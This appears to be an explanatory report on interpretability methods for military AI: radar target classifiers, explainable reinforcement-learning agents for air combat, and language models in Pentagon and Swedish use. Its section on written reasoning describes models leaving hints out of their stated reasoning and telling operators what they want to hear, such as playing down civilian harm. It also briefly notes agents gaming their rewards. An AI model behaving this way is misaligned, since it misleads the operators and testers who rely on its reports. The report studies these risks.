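Softmax turns the totals into 0.65 for "truck" and 0.35 for "tank". The operator can see that the model chose "truck" because it mostly classified the covered turret as a cargo bed and barely detected any tracks. If a second photograph clearly shows tracks, she can change the track score from 0.1 to 1. This adds 2.0 to "tank" and subtracts 2.0 from "truck", so the totals become 2.0 for "tank" and −1.0 for "truck", and the answer changes to "tank, 0.95" without retraining the model. An operator who disagrees with a heat map cannot correct the answer this way, because editing the map does not change the model's output.

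A mistaken correction has just as much effect. If she mistook the net for a cargo bed and raised the cargo bed score to 1, "truck" would rise to 0.93.

The choice of concepts also limits the model's accuracy. In its short descriptions of the targets in the MSTAR radar images, *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* calls both the BTR-60 and the BTR-70 wheeled amphibious armoured personnel carriers, and both the T-62 and the T-72 tracked medium battle tanks. A model that used only these descriptions could not distinguish the vehicles in either pair. Even if it always chose the more common member of each pair and identified every other target correctly, it would mislabel 468 of the 2,778 test images, so its accuracy could not exceed about 83%. Developers would need finer concepts, such as the spacing of the wheels, but a radar image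 may not show them clearly.

### Hidden information in a concept score

A concept bottleneck can exceed such a limit if its scores carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the network gives "wheeled" a score of 0.93 for every BTR-60 and 0.97 for every BTR-70. The weighted sum can separate the two vehicles with a threshold of 0.95, although an operator would read both scores simply as "wheeled". Leakage also undermines corrections. If an operator confirmed that a BTR-60 has wheels by raising its score from 0.93 to 1, the answer would change to "BTR-70".

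Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the standard design does nothing to prevent leakage. Training requires each score to predict its concept but allows it to contain other information. They add a training penalty for any information in the score beyond the concept itself.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes three ways to train the second step: on the true concept labels, on the network's predicted scores, or jointly with the first step. With the true labels, the second step never sees small differences between scores, such as 0.93 and 0.97, so it cannot learn to use them, but it can with the other two methods. The paper's heat maps of individual concepts also did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This is a weaker objection than leakage because such maps can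 themselves be false.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) looks for leakage in models that identify birds. If the score for "curved beak" responds to the bird's species through cues elsewhere in the picture, the second step learns to use that score as evidence of species. The paper tests for this by covering the body part a score describes and checking whether the score changes. It also finds a large gap between accuracy and what the concepts explain in a variant called the concept embedding model, which passes extra internal features to the second step alongside the scores. A buyer should therefore ask what information besides the concept scores reaches the final step.

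A tester could check a ship classifier in a similar way. A ship's type depends mostly on its superstructure, such as a bulk carrier's deck cranes, but *HullProbe* (2026) warns that a classifier can be highly accurate by relying on the hull. The method divides the hull and superstructure into three parts each (forward, middle and aft) and swaps parts with those of another ship. Each of the six parts is either original or swapped, so a tester can try all 64 (2⁶) combinations. If a score named "deck cranes" changed when only the hull was swapped, its name would be misleading.

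### The labour of labelling

Each training image needs a label for every concept as well as for its class. The 11-target version of MSTAR has 3,112 training images, so 20 concepts would require 62,240 judgements. Labelling the concepts once per vehicle type would take only 220 judgements, but every image of a T-72 would then carry the label "gun barrel", even when the barrel was hidden, and the network would learn to report barrels it could not detect.

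Language models can do some of this work for ordinary photographs. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), GPT-3 writes the concepts and CLIP, an image-text model, scores how well each one fits a picture. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses GPT-4o to list visible features of cars, such as "orange headlight", and then to identify which features each model of car has. This saves labour, but it assigns labels to each type of car rather than to each photograph, and radar images don't show a headlight's colour.

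Radar also lacks an everyday vocabulary for describing its data. In *Concept-Based Explanations for Millimeter Wave Radar Target Recognition*, Shang, Zheng and colleagues used experts' experience to define concepts for another kind of radar. They still call defining these concepts a significant challenge because non-experts find the data hard to read.

Software can compute some concept labels from the physics of radar echoes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable PolSAR Image Classification*, built a concept bottleneck for radar that sends and receives both horizontally and vertically oriented waves. Such data can be used to estimate how much of an echo comes from flat surfaces, from double bounces (off a wall and then the ground, for example) and from volumes such as foliage. One kind is labelled dominant if it makes up at least 40% of the echo and leads the next by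 at least 10 percentage points. Either of the others is labelled secondary if it is at least half as strong as the largest. An echo that is 55% double bounce, 30% surface and 15% volume would be labelled "dominant double bounce, secondary surface".

Experts still had to choose the thresholds and the sample areas. The model classifies land cover such as water, vegetation and dense city, but double bounces alone would not separate a tank from a truck. The journal version, *Toward Interpretable PolSAR Image Classification* (2026), reports high accuracy on several datasets. The literature on concept bottlenecks has no comparable results for military vehicles, ships or aircraft, so the case for using them on such targets rests on other kinds of images.

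### Comparing parts with stored examples

A prototype network avoids concept labels by learning typical parts from the training images. Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and others introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018). It classifies an image in three steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid, with a list of features for each cell.
2. The software compares each stored part, or prototype, with every cell and keeps the highest similarity.
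3. A final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each class.

Suppose the class "tank" has a turret prototype and a track prototype, which match the image with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6. If all weights are 1, "tank" scores 1.5. If the "truck" prototypes, a cab and a cargo bed, match at 0.3 and 0.4, "truck" scores 0.7.

During training, the software replaces each prototype with the features of the closest matching patch from a training image. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) explains that this lets the software display the patch. An operator sees a box on the new image, the training patch it matched, and how much the match added to the score. The operator can reject an answer if the matches look absurd.

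A developer can also remove a bad prototype, such as a patch of grass. This changes the model's answers to all later images, whereas correcting a concept score changes only one answer. Retraining the network after removing a prototype is slow, so *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents a method for making such edits in real time.

The network may match two patches that a person would see as unrelated. A single training patch also doesn't show which feature the match is based on, and whole training images displayed as similar cases have the same problem. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) try to reduce this ambiguity by showing several patches for each prototype, with comparable accuracy on standard photographs. If all the patches have the same shape but different brightness, the match is more likely based on shape.

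Conversely, the network can treat two images as different when they look the same to a person. According to *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), noise and JPEG compression can corrupt ProtoPNet's similarity scores. Compressed drone video and speckled radar images could cause this problem.

The box can also be misleading. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes how the software stretches the grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws the box around the highest values. But each cell in a deep network's grid can depend on a much larger area of the image than the one it covers, so a box around the turret may depend partly on the road.

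*Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from China's National University of Defense Technology, applies a part-based design to radar. The network learns to divide a vehicle into six parts and an aircraft into five, using only the class labels. It outputs each part's share in the decision but does not name the parts. On aircraft, the same part had the largest share for every type, so the shares do little to show an operator why the network chose one type over another. They are also weaker explanations than ProtoPNet's sums, because the final classifier uses a blend of the parts' features rather than simply adding up the shares.

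### Restricting what each part of the network sees

In *SAR-BagNet*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) locate the evidence exactly by limiting how much of the image each calculation can use. Each cell in the last layer depends on a patch of 19 by 19 pixels, whereas in an ordinary ResNet-18 it can depend on an area 432 pixels wide, which is larger than the whole radar image. The network has nine layers with 3-by-3 filters, each of which widens the patch by two pixels, so the width is 1 + 9 × 2 = 19.

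The network moves this patch across a 100-by-100 image one pixel at a time, producing an 82-by-82 map for each class. The class score is the average of its map, so each value shows exactly how much its patch contributed. A 19-pixel patch still spans several metres of ground at MSTAR's resolution, so it may contain much of a vehicle as well as some background.

Li, Feng and colleagues found that larger patches made the network more accurate but the maps less precise, so the developer directly trades accuracy against interpretability when choosing the patch size. Small patches cannot capture how distant parts of a vehicle fit together. SAR-BagNet did worst on the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, often confusing one with the other.

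The network identified 99.66% of the bulldozers correctly, but in an image of a D7 bulldozer, much of its evidence came from the background. This supports the view that networks can exploit MSTAR's backgrounds. It is better evidence than a post-hoc map because the background values are part of the network's score.

### Using the physics of the echo

A vehicle's radar echo comes largely from a few places where its shape sends the signal back strongly. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) describes the usual physical model, in which the total echo is the sum of the echoes from these places, or scattering centres. The strength of each centre's echo varies with the radar frequency f roughly as

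A × (f / f_c)^α

where A is the strength at the central frequency f_c and α depends on the shape. Together with the centre's length, α indicates what kind of surface produced the echo:

| Shape | α | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Two flat surfaces meeting at a right angle | 1 | Above 0 |
| Three flat surfaces meeting in a corner | 1 | 0 |
| Cylinder | 0.5 | Above 0 |
| Sphere | 0 | 0 |
| Tip of a corner | −1 | 0 |

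At a frequency 2% above the centre, an echo with α = 1 is about 2% stronger and one with α = −1 about 2% weaker. These differences are small, so noise can make the software infer the wrong shape.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, combine a scattering-centre model with a neural network. The method first fits scattering centres to the radar signal and groups them, usually into six components. It then trains the network to split its internal features into parts that match those components. A single final layer computes the class score as a weighted sum of these parts.

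An operator could see that the echo from one component, such as surfaces meeting at right angles, supported "T-72" more than the echo from another did. The paper shows that the weights differ between vehicles, but it does not provide a way to correct an answer. If a component came from a nearby fence, the natural correction would be to remove it, but the operator would need to understand radar echoes to do that, which takes more training than recognising a turret.

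The physical labels are also incomplete. One of the two grouping methods sorts the centres strictly by shape, but the other groups them by similarity, so a component can mix several shapes. The final layer also receives what is left after the software removes the six components, and this remainder has no physical label. As in a concept bottleneck, the answer can therefore depend on information the explanation leaves out. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the network's features matched the components, but they did not test whether people understood them.

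The explanation may leave out real parts with weak echoes. In *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that scattering-centre methods often miss such parts of an aircraft and so reconstruct its structure incompletely. They instead train a model to locate named key points and connect them into a stable structure, which an analyst could compare with an aircraft's known layout.

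### The Army's graph network

The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Southern California developed a graph neural network that shows an officer the evidence for its classification and the main alternatives. In *PAHD*, Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat each pixel of a radar image as a point linked to its eight neighbours. In each layer, the network averages the features of a point and its neighbours and combines the result with the point's own features. It then merges nearby points, and after several layers it assigns a probability to each vehicle type.

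The officer sees the most influential pixels in red and a list of the most probable target types. In one example, the software correctly identified a 2S1 howitzer with a probability of 53%, and the next candidate, a ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, had 34%. In another, it mistook a T-72 tank for a BRDM-2 scout car, but the list showed almost equal probabilities for the two, 27% for the scout car and 25% for the tank.

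Wijeratne and colleagues report that correct answers relied mainly on the vehicle and its shadow, while wrong ones often relied on the background. They advise officers not to depend solely on the output when the software misclassifies a target, but an officer does not know when that has happened. Red pixels in the background might serve as a warning, but the paper shows only two wrong answers and does not report how often correct answers have the same pattern. SAR-BagNet's results for bulldozers suggest that rejecting answers with this pattern would also discard many correct ones.

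This network is less interpretable than the other designs. The red pixels come from tracing influential points back through layers that nobody can read, so they are more like a heat map than a calculation a person can follow. The network's accuracy on MSTAR was 99.2%, which the paper reports as the highest of the methods it compared. However, one of the paper's two comparison tables lists a higher figure, 99.3%, for a convolutional network with attention, while the other lists 92.35% for that same network.

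### Accuracy beside black boxes

Some papers trained an interpretable model and ordinary networks on the same military or dual-use data. This table compares each interpretable model with the most accurate general-purpose black box in the same paper:

| Data | Interpretable model | Accuracy | Black box | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, ten vehicles | ProtoPNet | 78.34% | ResNet-18 | 99.05% |
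| MSTAR, ten vehicles | SAR-BagNet | 98.25% | ResNet-18 | 99.05% |
| FAST-Vehicle, nine vehicles | Part network | 77.78% | VGGNet | 69.76% |
| SAR-ACD, six airliners | Part network | 95.43% | GoogLeNet | 93.61% |
| OpenSARShip, six ship types | Scattering components | 85.14% | Inception-v4 | 54.55% |

ProtoPNet lost 21 points on radar images, much more than on photographs of cars, where it came within three points of its black-box counterpart. Li, Feng and colleagues attribute the loss to the differences between radar and ordinary images. But they were testing a competitor to their own model, and they enlarged the radar images from 100 to 224 pixels to suit ProtoPNet. A version designed for radar might do much better. SAR-BagNet's result may be slightly too high, because they chose its patch size using the same images on which they reported its accuracy.

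The FAST-Vehicle results are more informative than the MSTAR results because the test was harder. Zhao and colleagues trained the networks on images taken at a radar angle of 26 degrees and tested them at other angles. Their part network beat the best black box by eight percentage points at 31 degrees, but by less than one point at 45 degrees (58.79% against 57.94%). Adding parts to a standard radar network raised its accuracy from 59% to 73%, so the interpretable structure itself seems to have helped here.

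Wang and colleagues' model reached 99.96% accuracy on MSTAR, but they did not report results for an ordinary network trained on the same images with the same settings. Earlier methods had already reached 99.96%, so MSTAR leaves almost no room to show an advantage.

Their lead on ships is harder to interpret. The model identified nearly all the bulk carriers, container ships and ordinary cargo ships, which made up about three-quarters of the test images. It found only 31% of fishing vessels and none of the 165 general cargo ships. If every type counts equally, the model averages 66% and Inception-v4 averages 55%, so the lead shrinks from 31 points to about 12. The paper also reports exactly 31.40% for fishing vessels at nine of its eleven training-set sizes, which is surprising because the networks were trained on different amounts of data. A navy would want to repeat the experiment before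 relying on the result.

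## Explaining autonomous agents and language models

A target recognition model gives one answer per image, but the software that flies an uncrewed aircraft makes thousands of linked choices, and it may make one of them for its effect minutes later. Language models, which generate text one word or part of a word at a time, raise a different problem because they can produce a fluent reason for any answer, whether or not that reason reflects how they reached the answer.

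### Why a single moment explains little

Many autonomous systems learn by reinforcement learning. Software called an agent tries out actions in a simulator and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training shifts the agent towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. This produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which is usually a neural network.

Kar, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI*, give a simple example. Their simulated jet flies in a flat, two-dimensional world and must shoot a target before an enemy shoots it down. At each step, the network receives 13 numbers, such as the jet's heading and its distance from the enemy. It then estimates a value for each of six actions (hold course, turn left, turn right, speed up, slow down or shoot), and the jet takes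 the action with the highest value. This value, known as a Q-value, is the total reward the network predicts will follow from the action:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the best Q-value in the next situation)

where s is the situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Kar and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full size. The jet's choice can therefore depend mostly on events that have not happened yet.

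A heat map of one moment would colour the 13 numbers by how much they influenced the choice. It might show the enemy's distance and direction in red, but it would look much the same whether the jet was attacking the enemy, fleeing from it or flying around it. *MACIE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining groups of agents, notes that such maps show which features influenced an action but not what would have happened otherwise.

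LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's responses, has the same limitation. A NATO paper describes applying it to a chess program as a stand-in for strategic decisions. One way to apply it is to remove pieces at random, record how the program's evaluation changes, and give each piece a weight. A large weight on a knight would indicate that the evaluation depends on the knight, but the weights leave out the sequence of moves and replies that makes up a plan. Removing pieces also creates positions that would never arise in play, so the program's responses to them may be unreliable.

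The reward function is sometimes more informative than either method, and people can read it because developers write it by hand. The jet gets 200 points for hitting the target and loses 1,000 if the mission fails. It gains 10 points for each unit of distance it moves towards the target and loses 25 for each unit it moves away, so a jet that keeps flying into danger may be avoiding the penalty for moving away. It also earns 1.5 points more per step when it can see the enemy than when it can't. But the reward function only shows what the developers encouraged, and an agent may learn an unexpected way to collect the points.

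### Splitting the expected reward

Reward decomposition shows which of several goals favoured an action. Developers divide the reward into parts with meaningful names and train the agent to predict each part separately. The agent adds up the predictions for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose an uncrewed fighter can either turn in behind an opponent or fly straight at it. Its reward has three parts, and the agent predicts these values:

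| Part of the reward | Turn in behind | Fly straight at it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing at the opponent | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Staying behind the opponent | 7.0 | 2.0 | +5.0 |
| Closing the distance | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| Total | 12.5 | 11.0 | +1.5 |

The agent turns in behind the opponent. Flying straight would be better for aim and distance, but turning gains 5 points for position and loses only 3.5 on the other two combined. A pilot who thinks the aircraft should close in quickly can see that the disagreement is about how much being behind the opponent is worth. If the pilot is right, a developer could lower the weight on position and retrain the agent.

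This explanation is more faithful than most heat maps because the agent chooses its action by adding up these numbers. However, each number comes from a neural network whose calculations nobody can follow. The agent may predict 7.0 points for position because it has learned a sound tactic or because it has misjudged the opponent. Testers can check the predictions against the rewards the agent later receives. They can also compare mirror-image situations, such as an opponent on the left and the same opponent on the right, which should produce matching values.

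Developers also have to design the agent with this method in mind, because they cannot split the predictions of an agent trained on a single total reward without further training. *MACIE* adds that the method assumes the parts of the reward mean something to people. A part such as "staying behind the opponent" is easy to understand, but developers often add technical terms to a reward just to make training work.

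*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) tested whether heat maps and reward bars help people understand an agent. The study divided 124 people who were not AI experts into four groups to study an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw heat maps, another saw bars for the parts of the agent's reward, a third saw both, and the control group saw neither. Only the group with both scored significantly better than the control group on understanding the agent. This makes sense because a heat map shows what information the agent used and the bars show what it was trying to gain. A pilot, though, would have to take in both displays at once in a much faster and more complicated setting.

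### Replaying the alternative

An operator who asks "Why did you turn left?" often wants to know what would have happened if the aircraft had turned right. The developer can test this with a counterfactual replay, by returning the simulator to the moment of the decision, forcing the other action, and letting the agent continue. Because the opponent's behaviour may vary, the developer has to run both versions many times. If the mission succeeds in 85 of 100 replays after a left turn and in 60 of 100 after a right turn, the left turn was probably the better choice.

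A replay tests the decision itself, whereas reward decomposition only shows what the agent predicted. If, for example, the agent predicted a large benefit from turning left but the replays show none, the developer has found a mistake in the agent's predictions.

Kar and colleagues used a simpler method, comparing the average reward for each action the jet chose over 1,000 test flights with the average for the alternatives. Shooting and turning left earned more than the alternatives. Slowing down earned little because, the researchers explain, it exposes the jet to attack. But these averages combine 825 successful flights with 175 failures, so they describe how the jet generally behaves, and a reviewer can't use them to explain why a particular flight failed.

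Replays also depend on the simulator. After a real mission, nobody can rerun the enemy's decisions, so the reviewer has to assume how the enemy would have reacted to the other manoeuvre. An error in that assumption could make a poor decision look sound.

### Turning a policy into rules

Another approach is to summarise the whole policy in a form people can read. In policy distillation, the developer records the network's choices in many situations and trains a simpler model to copy them. The simpler model is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For the simulated jet, the first question might be whether a bullet is close. If so, the jet turns. If not, the next question might be whether the target is in range, and the jet shoots if it is and speeds up if it isn't.

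Such a copy is usually judged by how often it chooses the same action as the network. A copy that scores highly can still differ from the network in important ways. One of Kar and colleagues' simulated flights can last 2,000 steps, so a tree that matches the network 98% of the time could differ from it 40 times in one flight. Those differences might include the decision to shoot. If the tree flew the jet itself, one different turn could also take it into situations that the recorded examples didn't cover, where further mistakes become more likely.

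A larger tree can copy the network more closely, but it is harder to read. A tree with at most four questions in a row has up to 16 end points, which fit on one page. A tree with twelve questions in a row can have 4,096.

The developer can use the tree in two ways, and a buyer should ask which one a contractor intends. If the network still flies the aircraft, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong. If the tree replaces the network, people can follow the steps that control the aircraft, though it may fly less well. EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization* describes a paper from partners in a European project on standards for collaborative air combat. The paper, presented at a 2026 AI conference, extracts decision trees from networks that plan paths for several agents. Finding paths that avoid collisions is easier than fighting an opponent who reacts.

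A state machine summarises behaviour more broadly. It lists a few modes, such as "search", "approach", "attack" and "evade", and the conditions that trigger a switch between them. An operator who sees that an aircraft switches to "evade" whenever two opponents are within 20 kilometres can predict much of its behaviour without knowing every turn it will make.

Software can find such modes by grouping similar situations together. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) finds that these summaries help people understand an agent's general strategy, but that existing methods do not measure properties such as the policy's robustness. It adds that these methods struggle when several agents interact, because the important events may be spread widely over time. A person also has to name the modes. If someone labels a group of situations "evade" when the aircraft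 is moving into position for a shot, the diagram will mislead its readers.

### Probing for causes

Recordings of an agent's behaviour can suggest a false explanation. Suppose an aircraft usually turns for home when an enemy is near. If enemies tend to appear late in a mission, when fuel is low, low fuel may be the real reason for the turn. Only an experiment that changes one factor and keeps the other fixed can separate their effects.

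Charles River Analytics, an American company, built a system on this principle for DARPA's explainable AI programme, with researchers from the University of Massachusetts and Brown University. It is called CAMEL, short for "causal models to explain learning". According to Gunning and Aha, it works in three stages:

1. The user names concepts that matter in the task, and the software examines the network's internal features to find out how it represents them.
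2. The software runs experiments that systematically include or remove each concept, and builds a causal model of how the concepts affect the output.
3. It uses this causal model to explain a particular prediction or action, and presents the result as a short narrative that takes the user through the main concepts and their effects.

In the fuel example, suppose that at the same fuel level, the aircraft turns for home in 70% of simulations with an enemy nearby and 65% of those without one. The enemy's presence then adds only five percentage points. If cutting the fuel raises the rate of turning for home from 10% to 70%, the narrative should name fuel as the main cause.

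CAMEL's approach applies to image classifiers as well as agents. It can also describe how a change in the situation would have affected the outcome, which a heat map can't do. But its explanations include only concepts that someone has named. If the aircraft is reacting to a quirk of the simulator, such as the enemy always entering from the same side, the causal model will attribute the effect to other concepts or miss it. The narrative also simplifies the causal model, which in turn simplifies the network, so either step can introduce errors.

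*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) describes software that answers questions about an agent playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The user picks "why" or "why not" and an action, and the software displays a written answer beside the relevant part of a diagram that links actions to their effects. For "Why not build a barracks?", it could compare the links from barracks to soldiers to destroyed enemy units with the links from the action the agent took. The researchers generated the explanations before the experiment with human users, so the experiment did not test whether the software could answer during play.

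### Several aircraft at once

Explanations become harder when agents act as a team. Suppose one aircraft flies towards the enemy as a decoy while another attacks from the side. Viewed alone, the decoy's behaviour looks foolish because it takes a great risk and never shoots. If the team succeeds in 80% of simulations with the decoy and 45% without it, the decoy is clearly valuable, but a display covering only the decoy would not show this.

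Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) reviewed explanation methods for teams of agents and adapted several to simulated air combat in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, published in NATO's science and technology journal. They want to connect software-generated tactics with reasoning that people recognise, both for planning and for training military personnel. SUPSI, a Swiss university of applied sciences, points out that in this research one intelligent system manages a whole fleet of aircraft, which makes its decisions harder to interpret. The work shows that explanation methods designed for single agents can be applied to simulated air combat, but only tests with pilots and planners can show whether the methods help them make better decisions.

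If each aircraft decides for itself using only what it can observe, the order of events may vary from one run to the next even when every aircraft follows the same policy. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng address this by summarising the order in which agents complete tasks and where they cooperate. Their software also answers questions about when an agent does something, why it did not do something else, and what it does under given conditions. A commander would probably find "Aircraft 2 attacks only after Aircraft 1 has jammed the radar" more useful than a separate heat map for each aircraft.

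Kitware, which built the Pentagon's heat-map toolkit, is developing an interactive tool for the same problem, intended for tactical planners, system operators and AI developers (Kitware's *MIXTAPE*).

### RELAX and its user studies

Charles River Analytics has continued this work in its RELAX project ("Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability"). JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025) summarizes an electronic warfare podcast's interview with Jeff Druce, a senior scientist at the company. RELAX adapts its explanations to the user because an AI specialist and a generalist need different information. It offers graphics and text, and people in its studies could use whichever they preferred.

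Druce's team built scenarios in which an agent performed well in some situations and badly in others. They knew what drove the agent's decisions, so they could ask participants how they thought it worked and score their answers. They then tested whether people who were given explanations used the agent more appropriately. Druce said the results were statistically significant for all three of the team's hypotheses. Explanations gave people a more accurate understanding of the agent, helped them deploy it more effectively, and increased their trust in it.

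The second result is the most relevant to a military user, because knowing when to use an agent and when not to is of practical value to an operator. The experiment included situations in which relying on the agent was a mistake. Greater trust is harder to interpret. Druce described an increase in overall trust, which is less clearly good than an increase only where the agent performed well. DARPA's programme aimed for appropriate trust, which sometimes requires people to trust an agent less.

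This is a developer's account of its own product, and it omits the number of participants and the effect sizes. A statistically significant result can still be too small to matter in practice.

### Language models in military use

Language models had become part of American military operations by 2026. The best-known case is Anthropic's Claude. The policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) described Claude as reportedly integrated into the Maven Smart System. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC, adds that Maven used Claude to sort and analyse information.

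Maven no longer uses Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses in mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes" and in February declared the company a supply chain risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In September, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban later that month. In October, Palantir's technology chief said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

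Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Speed and popularity are weak evidence that users can check the answers. Michael also wants the Pentagon to keep several models available because the leading one can change every month. Testers would then have to repeat their work often, because good explanations from one model are not evidence that its replacement's will be good.

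The consequences of a fault in Maven are also growing. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring him a product unless they have put it through AI at least once. Another said the platform lacked features such as AI agents, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems.

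Other armed forces are experimenting with language models. MW COE's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* describes a wargame that a NATO-affiliated centre for mountain warfare held in Slovenia in September 2025 to explore how these models could support decisions.

### Reasons, sources and stated confidence

In a hypothetical example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, an analyst uses a system that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. A language model could add written reasons for the ranking. Each of these features needs a different kind of check, though an analyst might treat them as one explanation.

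Written reasoning is the most natural form of explanation for a language model. Many models generate a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. Because each new word depends on the words before it, these steps can influence the answer. A model can also give reasons when asked after it has answered. These are post-hoc explanations, like a caption written by a second network, because the answer is already fixed and the model only has to generate text that fits it.

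Cited sources are easier to check. If the software reports that a bridge can carry 60 tonnes and links to an engineer's survey, a planner can open the survey and should check that it supports the figure and is still current. Even a correct citation does not prove that the model used the document. A tester can investigate this by removing the survey and asking again, much as occlusion covers part of an image. If the answer is still 60 tonnes, the figure may have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the model's training data. A correct and current source is often enough for the planner, though, because she can use it to judge whether the bridge will hold, whatever the model relied on.

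A language model's answer may include a statement such as "I am 90% confident". The figure looks like a classifier's score, but the model generates it as part of the text. A tester can still measure its calibration, as with a classifier's score.

The model also calculates a probability for every word it could generate next, but this measures confidence in the wording as well as the facts. For example, it might give "tank" a probability of only 0.5, "armoured vehicle" 0.3 and "T-72" 0.1, although all three answers could describe the same object.

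Asking the same question several times avoids some of this problem. If nine out of ten answers name the same bridge, the model is at least consistent, but it may be repeating the same mistake, just as the networks in an ensemble can share a weakness. Ten answers also require about ten times the computing.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning as they test heat maps, by planting a clue. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a particular answer. If the clue changes the answer, a faithful account of the model's reasoning should mention the clue.

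In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned hints that had changed their answers. One hint was a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was no sign of a faithful one. Newer models have replaced both, and the percentages may not apply to them.

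In a military version of this failure, a staff officer might ask a model to compare two routes and mention that the general prefers the northern one. The model might then recommend the northern route, citing terrain and cover. Those reasons could all be true, but the officer would not learn that the general's preference had determined the recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this tendency to tell operators what they want to hear among the risks of such systems, and give the example of a system playing down an estimate of harm to civilians. Staff could test for it by asking the same question without the remark, or with the opposite preference.

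The same incomplete reasoning could mislead a military system's tester and incident reviewer as well as its operator. The tester would audit the system before use, the operator would monitor it during use, and the reviewer would investigate incidents afterwards. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' UK AI Security Institute report *Loss of Oversight*, which draws partly on 25 expert interviews, discusses how all three kinds of oversight may become harder.

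Chen and colleagues did not test a military system. Written reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete. If it contains a false statement about a river crossing, a planner can spot the error and reject the plan. Finding no errors is a much weaker reason to accept the plan, because the text may omit the consideration that decided it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to consider buying only systems with faithful, readable reasoning. A contractor could easily supply readable reasoning but would struggle to prove that it was faithful.

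### Swedish officers plan with a language model

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) has tested a language model with potential users. The Swedish Armed Forces asked FOI to develop a tool adapted to their method for planning under time pressure. According to Nordic Defence Sector, 71 people took part in two studies, one at a training programme for specialist officers in Halmstad and the other during an army tactics course in Skövde. The researchers used surveys, observation and group interviews.

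Many officers had high expectations, and the tool met some of them. It was most useful for quickly searching and summarising long texts such as orders, manuals and regulations. Several participants also liked using it to try out ideas. But they found it hard to write effective instructions, and the tool did poorly with maps and images, a serious weakness in tactical planning, which depends heavily on terrain. Zackarias Alenljung, a research engineer at FOI, said future tools would need to be part of a digital command system with live data from battlefield sensors.

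Many participants also said that checking the tool's answers took too long. If a draft plan contains ten factual claims and an officer needs two minutes to check each one, checking takes 20 minutes, about as long as people in the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment needed to produce their plans from scratch. An explanation saves time only if it makes checking faster. A link to the right paragraph of an order might do that, but a page of reasoning gives the officer more to read.

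This may be why FOI found the tools most promising at higher levels of command, where staffs handle large volumes of text. A referenced summary of 500 pages can save hours even if someone checks every reference, whereas a platoon leader has fewer documents and less time. FOI warned that the commercial models it used could put confidential information at risk. It recommends language models as a planning aid under careful human supervision.

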